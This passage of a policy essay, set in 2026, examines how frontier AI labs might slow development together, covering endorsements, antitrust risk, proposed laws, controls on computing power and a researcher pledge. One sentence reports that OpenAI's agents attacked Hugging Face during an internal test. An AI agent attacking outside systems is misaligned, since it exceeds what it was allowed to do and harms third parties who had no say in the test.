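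A deposit would make cheating less attractive. In the example, cheating gains a lab 3 units more than cooperating. If the assessor would catch half of all cheats, the deposit has to exceed 6 units, or about $830 million for the invented lab. If the assessor would catch 90%, about $460 million is enough. Better verification therefore allows a smaller penalty, which labs are more likely to accept.

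### Endorsements and obligations in 2026

The labs' public steps in 2026 had none of these features. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety Anca Dragan among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across all the leading labs, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

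The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

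Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and the heads of three rival labs endorsed it within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who wrote "Dario is right", and Altman, who agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". None of the three named a date, a model or a condition for slowing down. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know the call for pacing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

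On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. The reported terms concern how a company checks its own work, so a lab could meet all of them while training at full speed.

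| Step | What people endorsed | What it obliges a lab to do |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Tools for a possible slowdown | Nothing |
| September endorsements | A slower pace | Nothing about pace, though Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Nothing a court could enforce |
| OpenAI's November post | Shared limits and safeguards | Nothing yet |
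| Amodei's November essay | Five principles for a law | Nothing for rivals. Anthropic adopted its own delay and 14-day wait |

In its November post, OpenAI complained that it increasingly made important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A conditional agreement would solve that problem, but OpenAI hasn't said which labs would have to accept a limit before it would do so too.

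### Google's releases and the case against slowing together

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says leads an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google has not publicly announced a pause in training like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

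This does not show that Google sped up while its rivals slowed. A company releases a model weeks or months after training it, and Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. But if Google did slow its training, nobody outside the company can tell, so its endorsement gives a rival little reason to slow down.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, didn't join the endorsements. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, and had pointed out that Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The incentive he describes works best against harm to customers and does much less to protect everybody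 else. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when customers had no opportunity to reject the model.

Other critics think the established labs want to protect themselves. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" shouldn't write the rules, as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the proposed auditors would come from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries that only large labs could afford the lawyers needed to comply. He also says Amodei doesn't address how to control the regulators.

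A slowdown by itself would help Cohere catch up while the leaders stood still. The charge is more convincing when applied to the rules around a slowdown. If the largest labs chose the tests and the approved auditors, they could favor their own methods. They might also extend the rules to developers whose models are too weak to need them. A law could reduce this risk by applying only to the most capable models and giving smaller companies and outside scientists seats on the body that writes the tests.

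### Why an agreement to delay may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge some agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat others, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, whatever the justification. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could put a joint slowdown in the second group, since rivals who agree to develop products more slowly may be restricting output. The law firm thinks labs would be on much safer legal ground if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable.

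A good motive may not protect labs under competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. Labs that say competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

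Lawyers disagree about how far competition law limits agreements between labs to slow down. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the labs had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about joint safety protocols that would result in later releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restrictions necessary to a legitimate joint project.

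A slowdown agreement looks like a price-fixing cartel because, to work, both need a shared rule, a way to catch members who cheat and a way to punish them. A lab's lawyers may therefore object to the clauses that would make its rivals' promises believable.

On 18 September, four subscribers filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to each company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs' evidence includes the July letter and the endorsements of 12 September. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and Google's releases that autumn make this harder. American law also generally protects rivals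 who jointly petition the government, as the letter's signatories did.

If subscribers win an antitrust suit over a delay, federal law triples their damages. If a court found that the delay had cost ten million subscribers $10 each, the companies would owe $300 million. That is less than the hypothetical lab would lose by pausing, but enough to make its board seek legal advice before every conversation with a rival.

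European law may be riskier. The EU treaty specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For the invented lab, the maximum fine would be $4.8 billion, nearly twice the cost of an unprepared six-week pause. The treaty exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. A short pause for joint repairs might meet these conditions, but the companies would have to prove that it did.

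In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three carmakers had been working together on the cleaning technology. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. Labs could make the same mistake if they agreed not to exceed a shared safety standard. An agreement that treats the standard as a minimum is much easier to defend.

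### Safer kinds of cooperation

A lab can lawfully decide on its own to slow down, and it can also share a good deal of information with its rivals. In 2014, the American competition agencies said that exchanging technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for AI, though not for agreements about pace.

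| What labs do together | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Report incidents, model flaws and criminal uses | Low |
| Share defences and run joint safety tests | Fairly low, if they share no business plans |
| Set technical standards | Moderate, especially if a standard shuts out smaller rivals |
| Discuss release dates or spending on training | High |
| Agree to train more slowly | Very high without government support |

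Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman also said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption. Amodei had asked for only a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Yet *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible if the companies can legally discuss safety now but can't agree on pace without antitrust risk.

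Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and promised a meeting to any leading lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

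By late November, neither Congress nor the agencies had publicly granted an exemption, and the agencies had not replaced their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Biden administration withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, and the agencies had asked for comments on new ones but issued none by the summer of 2026. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department is considering guidance on AI safety.

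A government could permit a joint slowdown in several ways. The Justice Department can review a written plan and say whether it intends to sue. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to an exemption from Congress, and one pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. But the department's answer doesn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing. An existing law on joint research can limit damages for companies that register a project, though Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial.

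The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow the agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used the Act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Nobody knows whether courts would accept this defence for an agreement to produce less, since Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase production.

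The simplest method is for the government to impose the slowdown by law. Labs that obey the law haven't made an agreement with each other, and it also covers a lab that would have refused to sign one.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants a federal law built on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* finds his plan more detailed than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

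| Principle | What the law would require | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report before a lab trains a frontier model or uses it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Who decides whether the report is good enough |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed organisations, with power to block release, training or internal use | How much risk is unacceptable |
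| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with access close to an employee's | How they can publish without revealing trade secrets |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | When a slightly improved model counts as new |
| Pacing | Proof of safety before a lab advances past set thresholds | Where the thresholds are, and what would count as proof |

The power to block internal training is the most important change. It would give someone outside the lab authority over the stage when the lab builds a dangerous model, whereas existing American laws mostly require documents. thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the reports and tests would constrain labs much. He thinks any lab could game such reports, and points to the separate document that Anthropic wrote for Californian law.

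Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. This weakens the claim that he is seeking protection for Anthropic, since a company with that aim would normally ask for a single national rule and a shield against lawsuits.

OpenAI's proposal is at an earlier stage. OpenAI calls for standards that allow for different technical methods, apply consistently and don't put cautious labs at a disadvantage, and it acknowledges that interpreting them will take judgement. The proposal doesn't specify whether a regulator, an auditor or the labs themselves would interpret them. If the labs did, the standards would depend on the same agreement between competitors that worries the antitrust lawyers.

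Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Any strong bill faces a president who has called the danger a "HOAX". The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, which he thinks is possible. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override.

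Wiblin expects more agreement on narrower measures. Neither party likes the possibility that China is stealing model weights, and Congress could require labs to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Such a law might pass as a measure against spying, but it would also legally require labs to pause when safeguards are missing. It would force rivals to do something similar to what Anthropic says it is doing voluntarily this winter.

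### China and limits on computing

An American law can't slow Chinese labs, and Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He estimates that lead at six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up at most a quarter of it, so Chinese competition is a weak argument against such a short delay. But Amodei would also like an extra year or two for alignment research, and by his figures the United States can't get that much time unless China slows down too.

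He suggests lengthening the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models. This may give the United States more to bargain with, as Wiblin thinks, but it also makes the offer look hostile. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper *China Daily* wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular discussion of AI with China. Axios reported that the American side called the discussion the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. They could use the incident channel to report that a model has failed a test, which a shared trigger for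 slowing down would require, but neither country has promised to slow down when it receives such a report.

Each country would also want proof that the other was complying. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by someone who works for the campaign group PauseAI, combines several ways to enforce a limit on training. Governments would register advanced chips and track them from factory to data centre, and sellers would have to identify their customers. Some chips would need a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. Others would work only in small fixed groups, which would make it hard to combine them for a large run. Inspectors would later compare the records with the chips they found.

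Inspections alone would be too slow. The paper mentions possible thresholds of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a computing cluster. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the training limit in about 28 hours. Even at 40% of full speed, it would take less than three days. Inspectors who visited once a month would discover the breach after the model had been trained, so the chips would have to enforce the limit.

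Most chips already in use lack such controls, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware needs more research. They would have experts lower the limit as training methods improve. They don't assume governments are willing to carry out any part of the plan. It would take years to put in place, so it can't support a slowdown in early 2027. But China and the United States would need something like it for a pause longer than the American lead.

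### A pledge by researchers

Researchers could try to slow their labs without waiting for companies or governments. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, suggests that researchers pledge to stop work on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees at every leading lab make the same pledge. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

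A secure website would keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of signers at each lab without identifying the labs. The idea came partly from an agreement among biologists to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The proposal would begin with a survey to find out which version of the pledge researchers might accept.

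The July letter shows that many employees are worried, but signing it carried little risk, whereas they could lose their jobs over the pledge. The author lists further obstacles. The website has to confirm that signers work at a lab, without alerting their employer. Some people can't afford months without pay. Foreign researchers on some American visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, which is shorter than a three-month stoppage. Researchers in China could face worse than dismissal. Some employees may think their work is harmless, or that the stoppage would achieve nothing. American labour law also protects a strike over pay better than a refusal to build a product that might endanger the public.

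The wording makes the pledge unlikely to take effect. The author's list of labs includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and too few signatures at any one of them would release the signers at the other six. If N were 100, the invented lab would lose at most 100 of the 1,600 technical staff who don't work on safety, or about 6%. That might not slow it much unless the signers included the few people who know how to run its largest training jobs. A commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, and the author agreed that a walkout may not matter for much longer.

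A better version would count a share of the staff in the most important teams, require only the leading labs, and begin with staff refusing for two weeks to work on anything except safety. Two weeks is short enough for people with visas or mortgages to consider, and a lab that had prepared its safety projects could give them useful work. Donors could promise to cover legal costs and lost wages before anyone signed. Somebody would still have to organise it, and the author cannot currently lead the project.
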